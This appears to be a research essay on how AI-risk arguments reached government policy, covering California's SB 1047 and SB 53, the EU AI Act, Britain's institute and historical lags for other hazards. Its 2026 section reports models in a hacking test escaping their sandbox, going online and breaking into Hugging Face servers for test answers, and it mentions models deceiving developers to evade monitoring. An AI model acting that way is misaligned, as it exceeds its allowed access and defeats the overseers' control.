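Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should make such rules. Only a year earlier, Altman had signed the extinction statement and asked Congress for a licensing system. The scientists and companies behind that statement split once a bill proposed obligations for the companies.

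### Why the governor vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His objections were to the bill's method.

He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for important decisions.

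The point about small models is a reason to extend the bill, since the veto left models of every size without these rules. France, Germany and Italy had made the point about uses in Brussels the year before, and it is just as weak where a model evades its overseers. Size is also a better guide to the risk of losing control than to most other risks, because that fear is about the most capable systems, which have generally needed the most computation.

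Newsom's remaining objection, that rules should be based on "empirical evidence and science", is harder to answer. He contrasted the bill with laws he had signed against "specific, known risks", but he also wanted to act before a catastrophe. Both are possible only if there is good evidence before the catastrophe, which Bostrom's treacherous turn gives some reason to doubt. Newsom cited the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing as an example of the scientific approach. Less than nine months later, the federal government renamed the institute and rewrote its remit.

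The veto message doesn't show how much the industry's campaign mattered, though Newsom noted near the start that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

### California's second attempt

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 drops the vetoed bill's duties to build in a shutdown control and to hold back an unreasonably risky model.

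Yet SB 53 describes loss of control more exactly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also requires companies to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California thus put loss of control in the binding text, while the EU left it to a recital and a voluntary code. California asked companies to do less, which probably made it easier to be frank about the reason for the law.

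By September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had signed two more laws, which brought back outside scrutiny of AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and that AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law contains SB 1047's "kill switch", the power to stop a model.

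### What happened to the measures of 2023 and 2024

| Measure | What happened next | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | A voluntary federal testing scheme |
| British AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Advising the prime minister on loss of control |
| American AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | Still open, with a narrower remit |
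| EU rules for the largest models | Applied from August 2025 as planned | The Commission can fine companies |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Lawmakers postponed them in May 2026 | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended companies' duty to report large training runs and test results. A president can cancel a predecessor's order by signing a new one, while the EU had to pass another law just to change some dates.

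The White House later asked for part of the same information. In an order, Trump asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a framework for testing these models in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and deals with hacking. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what would make a model fail the tests.

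The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names for different reasons. British ministers wanted theirs to concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This removed the part of its remit closest to the ethics principles but kept loss of control. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the American renaming as a break with regulation. The renamed center was to study "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" excludes most of Bostrom's argument, since a treacherous turn is by definition hard to demonstrate in advance.

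The American center may nonetheless become more permanent than the institute it replaced. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In Europe, the delay affected the rules that came from the ethics guidelines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Lawmakers then postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, by 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, covering companies' quality management. The EU therefore still had no technical standard for what "fairness"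 requires of a program like COMPAS, ten years after ProPublica's investigation.

The delay postponed the rules but did not repeal them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as the ninth prohibited practice. The rules for the largest models kept their dates, partly because companies can follow the Code of Practice without waiting for a standard. The provisions on systemic risk took effect before those based on the ethics principles, though they were added to the bill later and in far less detail.

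### The argument returns in 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test. The fullest retelling from an official Chinese outlet is Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI escapes control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Researchers were measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. They had loosened the models' safety restrictions but had not given them direct access to the internet. The models used a flaw to get online, inferred that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

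Zhong then explains the episode with Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and names him, so the source of the idea is clear. The incident supports only part of the argument. The models pursued their assigned goal in ways nobody intended, which *Concrete Problems* would call reward hacking, but Zhong does not report that they resisted shutdown. Zhong also uses the story politically, presenting it as proof that America pays too little attention to safety.

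*Qiushi* went further in print that November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. That one sentence contains Good's mechanism, Bostrom's misaligned goals and the existential outcome, and the writer does not attribute them to anyone else.

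*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the Qiushi essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. Qiushi belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not to a ministry, so the essay counts as a mention at most. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance together"), proposes red lines and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment.

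In Washington, the summer's incidents led to several proposals but no federal law. LaCasse reports that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bill largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about extinction. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

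A letter to the Senate that month, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for mandatory standards set by the government and referred to "plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen, which had helped to hold a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights in 2023. At least one group that had worried about present harms was now willing to sign a letter that raised existential risk, the other side's concern.

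The most radical proposal, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says they define this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. No official text in 2024 included such a limit on building AI.

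Casar and Sanders would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Bostrom's argument would lead an inspector to look for these signs, but a regulator would need a strict definition of each, because ordinary chatbots can already mislead people. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, did not endorse the ban. The proposal also fails the test for a mention, since no public body has adopted it.

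Trump meanwhile adopted the word "superintelligence" but rejected the argument about its dangers. In September he told the United Nations that he would use the word because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that days later he compared warnings of extinction to hoaxes and refused to put "brakes" on AI, since America was leading China "by a lot". *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Searching official documents for the title of Bostrom's book would therefore soon return many American results that don't show uptake of his argument.

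Britain did more to back up its statement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point, and that people might be unable to control it. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits Britain to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first of the compact's four aims is for AI to do what people want, and for people to be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

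Burnham, a Labour prime minister, was acting on advice from the AI Security Institute, which a Conservative prime minister had launched at Bletchley. Its directors had written to him the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham's statement is a clearer acceptance of the argument than the 2021 strategy, because it explains how control might be lost. But he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so the British government was still relying on their consent.

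### Did the movement fail?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence on policy in either country. Kalish grants that the movement had most of the features of an epistemic community, but attributes its failure to competition between great powers. American officials were receptive under Biden, then turned to deregulation and to using AI for strategic advantage. China supported AI ethics principles and gave experts official roles, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

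Competition with China explains the federal government's inaction well. Nearly two years after the repeal of Biden's order, no federal law deals with loss of control, and Trump refused to slow down because of the American lead over China. It explains California's veto of SB 1047 less well. Newsom's veto message does not mention China, and the companies that fought the bill had ordinary commercial reasons.

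Kalish finished the thesis in April 2025, three months after the repeal and before SB 53, the Hugging Face incident and the *Qiushi* essay. In Washington, the idea has outlasted the institutions that carried it. The order is gone, but senators are drafting stronger measures than it contained. Still, survival alone shows little, since the fear of machine supremacy has been in print since 1863 and governments did nothing about it for most of that time. The July incident may also have done more than the movement to revive the idea in 2026.

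The reply fits Britain and the EU badly for a different reason, which is that their institutions still exist. Britain's institute kept its staff and its access to ministers through a change of government and a change of name. The EU's rules for the largest models are in a regulation that no single leader can revoke. The American failure is serious because the United States is one of the two countries with the most advanced AI, both of which Kalish studied, but it would be wrong to say the movement failed in London, Brussels or Sacramento.

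The test of uptake in China is whether statements like Qing Yuan's lead to duties for Chinese companies. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks by September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. An agreement that constrained both countries' companies would be strong evidence against Kalish's explanation, under which rivalry should prevent one. China's short official record of the meeting gives little detail about the guardrails.

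## Is ten years fast?

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, ten years and nine days after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain. Ten years is about the average age of the research that policy documents cite. Governments took 13 years to agree a treaty on the ozone layer, while American biologists waited two years for rules on gene splicing. The Act also came about 60 years after Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, so the answer depends heavily on the starting date.

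### Two clocks for each idea

This table dates the risk argument from Bostrom's book and then from Good's paper.

| Official step | Level | From July 2014 | From 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Mention | 2 years 3 months | 51 years |
| Britain's AI strategy, September 2021 | Acceptance | 7 years 2 months | 56 years |
| Bletchley Declaration and British institute, November 2023 | Acceptance by many countries; institution | 9 years 4 months | 58 years |
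| AI Act published, July 2024 | Binding rule, not yet in effect | 10 years | 59 years |
| Duties on the largest models begin, August 2025 | Binding rule, in effect | 11 years 1 month | 60 years |

Starting with Good adds 49 years to every row, so the first mention takes about 23 times as long and the published law six times as long. The choice of starting date therefore matters most, proportionally, for the governments that seem to have acted fastest.

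The gaps between the rows are the same whichever starting date one uses. The step from mention to acceptance took four years and 11 months, the step from acceptance to institution took two years and two months, and the law followed eight months later. No single government took these steps in order, so the shortening gaps do not show that any one government sped up. The White House supplied the mention, Britain the acceptance and the institution, and the EU the law, which it had begun to write for other reasons. More than five years after its 2021 strategy, Britain still has no law on loss of control.

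The table also leaves out the short-lived reporting rule in President Biden's order of October 2023, which came nine years and three months after the book.

Bostrom's book is still the better starting point, because hardly anyone lobbied governments about Good's idea for decades after 1965. But anyone who says that governments took up the idea in two years should add that its main mechanism had been in print for half a century. Starting from 2012, when both of Bostrom's theses were in print, would add only about two years to each lag.

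The ethics principles have no founding book, so the count of years has to start from a harm. One defensible start date is May 2016, when ProPublica made biased risk scores a public issue. Another is 2006, when Whiteacre's study reported the same kind of unequal error in a different risk score.

| Official step | Level | From May 2016 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's code for robotics engineers, February 2017 | Mention | 9 months | 11 years |
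| European Commission's expert group first meets, June 2018 | Institution, but temporary | 2 years 1 month | 12 years |
| Commission supports the seven requirements, April 2019 | Acceptance | 2 years 11 months | 13 years |
| AI Act published, July 2024 | Binding rule, not yet in effect | 8 years 2 months | 18 years |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring begin, February 2025 | Binding rule, in effect | 8 years 9 months | 19 years |
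| First duties on high-risk systems due, December 2027 | Binding rule, in effect | 11 years 7 months | 21 years |

The nine months in the top row don't really measure how quickly Parliament responded. Its committee had a draft ready in May 2016, the same month as ProPublica's investigation, and could hardly have learned from it. Counting from the Asilomar principles of January 2017 would cut the lag to one month, which is even less meaningful.

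The later rows are more useful. The Act was published seven years and five months after Parliament's resolution, and seven years and nine months after the White House mentioned superintelligence. The two ideas therefore took almost equally long to get from a first mention into law, largely because the same Act included both.

### How old is the research that officials cite?

Overton is a database of policy documents and the research they cite. Szomszor and Adie (2022) analysed 4,504,896 of its documents, from governments, think tanks, charities and intergovernmental organisations, and found that the cited research was about ten years old on average. This figure hardly changed between 2000 and 2020 and did not differ significantly between broad fields of research.

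By that standard, an argument from 2014 was of perfectly average age when it turned up in a law in 2024. But the age of a citation is not the same as a lag. Suppose that a paper comes out in 2000 and policy documents cite it in 2003, 2010, 2015 and 2020. The average age of these citations is

(3 + 10 + 15 + 20) ÷ 4 = 12 years

although the paper took only three years to reach its first official reader. Officials who go on citing a classic raise the average every time, however fast they were to discover it. The average also says nothing about how long anyone took to set up an institution or pass a law, since a ministry can cite a paper for decades and do neither.

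The average depends on the sample too. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) uses the same database and reports an average of 6.7 years for all policy documents and 5.8 for those on climate change. But it counts only cited papers published between 1996 and 2019, which lowers the averages by leaving out older ones. It also gives 13.1 years as the average age of the references in scientific papers, so officials do not seem to rely on older work than scientists do.

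The time a paper takes to get its first policy citation is a closer comparison for the time an argument takes to get a mention. *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow* (2023) checked 7,739 papers from leading British universities, published between 2008 and 2013, six times up to 2021. Most kinds of attention come soon after publication, but a first policy citation was most likely five to seven years after it. Of the papers from 2012, 0.7% had a policy citation within two years, 4.4% within five and 9.3% within nine. The company that supplied the data began collecting policy documents only in 2013 and kept adding sources, so some of the delay may come from the growth of its collection.

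*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) reports a much shorter wait. It links 230,737 papers to documents that intergovernmental organisations issued between 2015 and 2023, and finds that the average time to a first citation was one to two years in most fields. The short window explains part of the difference. A paper from 2021 cannot show a lag of more than two years in data that end in 2023, so a first citation in 2028 would not be counted. Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that the window makes their lags shorter than those in historical studies.

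Neither study is a good benchmark for a book, and *Superintelligence* was a bestseller with famous admirers, unlike most journal articles. The White House's 27 months fall between the two results.

Medicine offers a better parallel for acceptance, because a body that issues a clinical guideline endorses the findings behind it. Morris and colleagues reviewed several studies that measured the time between publication and a British guideline. One found a median of eight years and a range from zero to 49. Another found an average of nine years for mental health and 13 for heart disease. Doctors can also adopt a treatment too readily. For 25 years they widely gave lidocaine to heart patients as a precaution, without evidence that it worked.

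These averages also don't show how fast a system can move when it has to. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how the often-quoted 17-year gap between medical research and its use could shrink to 17 months for a vaccine.

### What the citations miss

Most policy documents cite no research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in Overton and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. An average based on citations therefore describes only the minority of officials who cite research, and this group seldom includes legislators.

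Overton also identifies research by its DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to articles. Many books and web pages don't have one. Britain's 2021 strategy, for example, links to a magazine article, which Overton would not normally count as a scholarly citation.

Studies of AI policy documents suggest that research usually reaches them second-hand. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, traced more than 1.6 million links between nearly 10,000 such documents and research articles. They report that about 94% of the paths were indirect, meaning that one policy document cited another, which had cited the research. The document in between often came from an intergovernmental organisation. The AI Act took its wording about control from the Bletchley Declaration in much the same way. The Act doesn't cite Bostrom directly, so a count of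 direct references would miss this route.

Asatani and colleagues also measured how far a few scientists dominate the research that intergovernmental organisations use. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists whose work these organisations cited accounted for 30% of the cited papers. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the cited scientists accounted for the same share, and the most-cited authors had no clear core of collaborators. The risk argument, by contrast, reached Washington through a close network of donors, fellows and think tanks. Both can be true because Asatani and colleagues counted papers cited in international documents, while the network worked through staff, testimony and private proposals.

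*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the number of AI policy documents had grown substantially since 2018. Once governments publish hundreds of texts on a subject, almost any idea about it is likely to appear in one of them. The White House's mention in 2016 came before this growth, so it is more impressive than a similar paragraph would have been in 2023.

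Publication dates have also become a less reliable starting point, because counting from a journal article's date misses any influence the paper had earlier as a preprint. American research papers on AI and policy increasingly cite preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), 3 of 108 such papers cited one in 2015, compared with 580 of 1,535 in 2024. These are academic papers, not government documents, but officials can read preprints too. Google praised one preprint, *Concrete Problems*, to the White House a few months after it appeared.

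### Warnings about other dangers

Citations can't show how long governments take to create a body or a binding rule, so that comparison has to come from other warnings.

| Danger | Warning | Public body | Binding rule | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | UN coordinating committee, 1977 | American ban on most aerosols with CFCs, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4; 13 |
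| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Federal advisory committee, 1974 | Conditions on federal grants, 1976 | 2 |
| Asteroid impacts | 1980 | NASA office, 1998 | American law ordering a search, 2005 | 25 |
| Climate change | 1896 | IPCC, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 101 |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | 1986 | None | None | 40 and counting |
| Superintelligence escaping control | 2014 | British institute, 2023 | AI Act, 2024, in a recital | 10 |

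The ozone case is the usual example of a fast response. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. UNEP's *MP Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone* dates the treaty that followed to 1987, 13 years later. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The contents list of *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the agreement, puts the American ban on CFC aerosols in 1977 and 1978. The United States banned a profitable product about four years after a theoretical warning, and well before anyone had seen the hole.

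The ban seriously weakens the claim that ten years is remarkably fast for a danger nobody has observed. The comparison is not quite fair, because chemists could test parts of Molina and Rowland's theory in a laboratory, and manufacturers could use other propellants in spray cans. But the ban still shows that governments can impose a costly rule on the basis of an argument.

Concerns about recombinant DNA reached government even faster. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an advisory committee by October. The scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, and the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers it funded, so private companies could ignore them.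 The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them law within its limits in 1977. The scientists who raised the alarm were also doing the experiments, and the NIH was already funding many of them.

The climate debate, like the one about superintelligence, has no obvious starting date. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the planet and, Bornmann and colleagues note, welcomed a hotter climate for northern Europe. Good similarly described the mechanism that would lead to superintelligence and looked forward to the result. Counting from Arrhenius, governments took 92 years to found the IPCC, the panel that assesses climate science for them, and 101 to adopt the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions. But Bornmann and colleagues also treat the World Climate Conference of 1979 as a milestone in the debate beyond science. Counting from that conference,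 governments took nine years to found the panel, almost exactly as long as Britain took to found its AI institute after Bostrom's book.

Asteroids may be the most similar risk to AI, since a large impact could also end civilisation and nobody alive has witnessed one. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues published evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1998 NASA opened an office for it. A 2005 law required the agency to find 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by the deadline it had found fewer than half of them. Since a legal duty with a numerical target and a deadline did not secure the result, an entry in the last column of the table does not mean that the problem was solved.

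The history of nanotechnology most closely resembles that of AI, up to a point. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world. In 2003, 17 years later, a US law ordered a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. No government has regulated such machines since. Governments did make rules about the ordinary risks of very small particles. For example, the EU decided in 2009 that cosmetics companies must name nanomaterials on their labels.

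Moral ideas can take much longer to reach governments. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. EU governments first recognised animals as sentient 208 years later, in a treaty protocol they signed in 1997. A Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead, and 13 years later, by 1981, American states had a model law that said so.

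### The cases people remember

These examples are not a random sample. People remember the ozone case because the treaty worked, so anyone looking for precedents will find it long before a warning that no minister read.

Citation research gives a rough idea of how many ideas don't reach governments. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) examined 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. Newer papers had less time to be cited, but the share was still only 6.5% for papers from 2010. In mathematics and computer science it was 0.93%.

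The average lag of five to seven years covers only papers that were eventually cited. If 94 papers in 100 go uncited for ten years, the typical paper waits at least ten years for a first citation and may well never get one. An argument about superintelligence that got any official mention, whether after two years or ten, therefore did better than most published work.

Collections of cautionary tales have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes hazards on which governments acted too late. It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and reports that British factory inspectors investigated in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence to do more. Doctors and scientists warned about lead in petrol between 1922 and 1925, and the phase-down ran from 1977 to 1995. Almost any response looks fast beside these examples, because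 the editors chose cases in which early warnings had gone unheeded.

The headings of one chapter, on the plastics chemical vinyl chloride, describe early warnings between 1930 and 1961, which industry met with indifference, and then a "swift" response by governments in 1974. That year, the company B. F. Goodrich announced that workers had died of a rare liver cancer. Governments responded swiftly to the announcement, but decades after the first animals became sick.

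Critics of precaution reply that such collections leave out the false alarms. In a second volume from the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They confirmed four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But they counted a case only if a government had regulated and there was later high confidence that the danger was not real. This excludes mistaken warnings that every government ignored, which a study of how long governments usually take to act has to include.

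Nobody yet knows whether the warning about superintelligence will prove true, so how quickly it reached governments does not show whether they were prompt or gullible.

One partial remedy is to compare ideas that looked equally promising before anyone knew how they would fare. Many of the people who worried about superintelligence in the 1990s also worried about the nanotechnology Drexler described. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above badly programmed superintelligence. An observer at the time would have had no obvious reason to expect that by 2023 there would be public institutes for the risks of superintelligence but none for those of nanotechnology. This compares only two ideas, but they were not selected for their success.

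Some AI policy proposals also failed. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons". The idea reached an official text sooner than most do, but it never became law. No government imposed the pause that thousands of people demanded in 2023. Both proposals had a short lag to first official mention, but neither reached a later stage for which a lag could be measured.

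### Fast to mention, slower to bind

The White House took 27 months to mention the risk argument, which was fast. A first policy citation is most likely after five to seven years. Congress took ten years to ask NASA about asteroids, and it took 17 years for an American law to mention self-replicating nanomachines. Congress moved faster on CFCs, holding hearings within six months of Molina and Rowland's paper. A mention is also the least demanding kind of uptake, and this one came with advice to do very little. The ethics principles had no meaningful lag, because officials were among the first to write them.

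Governments took an ordinary amount of time to accept the risk argument. Britain took seven years, close to the eight-year median for a British medical guideline, and the countries at Bletchley took two years longer to accept about half of the argument. The European Commission accepted the ethics requirements much faster, less than three years after ProPublica's investigation, but the Commission had ordered the text.

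Britain's AI Safety Institute took nine years to arrive, which is fairly fast for a danger of this kind. NASA took twice as long to open an office for asteroids, and the IPCC took about as long on the more generous count. Committees were set up much sooner for ozone, in three years, and for recombinant DNA, in three months. But those committees mostly coordinated or advised, whereas the institute had £100 million and its own testers.

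Ten years is ordinary at best for binding rules. The Montreal Protocol took three years longer, but it made countries cut production of the chemicals that Molina and Rowland had warned about. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and a recital lists loss of control as one example. The Act is closer in strength to the NIH guidelines, which took two years. On ethics, the EU published the Act eight years after ProPublica's investigation, but the main duties will not apply until more than 11 years after it, even if the EU does not postpone them again.

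Governments have been slowest to act on the problem Bostrom cared about most. As of December 2026, 12 years and five months after he published *Superintelligence*, no government requires anyone to solve the control problem before building a superintelligence.

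## Why did governments act when they did?

Britain and the European Union had begun to act on AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier, and British ministers had promised to take the risk of non-aligned AI seriously 14 months earlier. ChatGPT may help explain why Britain had a public institute for AI safety within a year of the release, but other causes must account for the earlier steps. A model from political science helps to separate these causes.

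### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published the model in 1984 after studying the federal government. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, summarise it and its later refinements. Kingdon thought that policymaking often consists of solutions looking for problems. He described three processes, or "streams", that run more or less independently:

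- In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve the government's attention. Bad statistics, failing programmes and dramatic "focusing events" help them make their case.
- In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often before there is any demand for them. A proposal does better if it is feasible, affordable, acceptable to other specialists and likely to win a majority.
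- In the political stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to support.

A policy window opens when a crisis makes a problem urgent, or when a new government or a change in public mood makes politicians receptive. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their favourite proposal to whatever is worrying politicians. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that agendas change fast but proposals take a long time to develop, and that most windows close before anyone can use them.

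A window is easy to find in hindsight, because something dramatic has nearly always happened recently. The model is more useful for its testable prediction that a successful proposal should be older than the event that made it popular.

The political opportunity for the AI Act came without a disaster. It came in December 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen became president of the European Commission after promising AI legislation. The Commission's expert group had published its ethics guidelines eight months earlier.

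The United States had no such combination. American officials had adopted the language of the ethics principles without a bill to go with it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's model to 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Officials mentioned ethics remarkably often, but they seldom cited an event or statistic as evidence of ethical harm or proposed a specific remedy. Most of their concrete plans were for research, data, skilled workers and defence. Schiff suggests that some ethical aims, such as reducing inequality, had no technical fix and conflicted with the goal of faster innovation.

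### What ChatGPT changed

If ChatGPT prompted governments to act, official activity should have grown faster after its release in November 2022 than before. Most of the figures below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. They cover all kinds of AI and include budget bills that mention it only in passing.

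| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills passed by the US Congress | 9 | 1 |
| AI laws passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |
| New national AI strategies | 6 | 8 |

Legislators talked about AI much more in 2023, but the long-term trend was already upward. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), mentions had grown nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022. That is an average yearly growth of

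6.5^(1/6) ≈ 1.37

or 37%. At the same pace, legislators would have mentioned AI about 1,700 times in 2023, so only about half of that year's increase was above the trend.

The doubling of bills in Congress in 2023 was also partly due to timing. Members introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, so 2021, also a first year, is the fairer comparison. Members proposed 134 bills that year, and the 2023 total was 35% higher.

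The number of new laws fell, which fits Kingdon's view that agendas change faster than legislation. Some laws followed later, with American states passing 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

A forum post, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, reports a much larger jump, from 0.15 regulatory events a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards, based on a list compiled by hand. But tests of whether public attention had led to regulation were inconclusive, since attention, technology and law might all have been rising together. A list compiled this way will also include more events from years when more people were writing about AI regulation.

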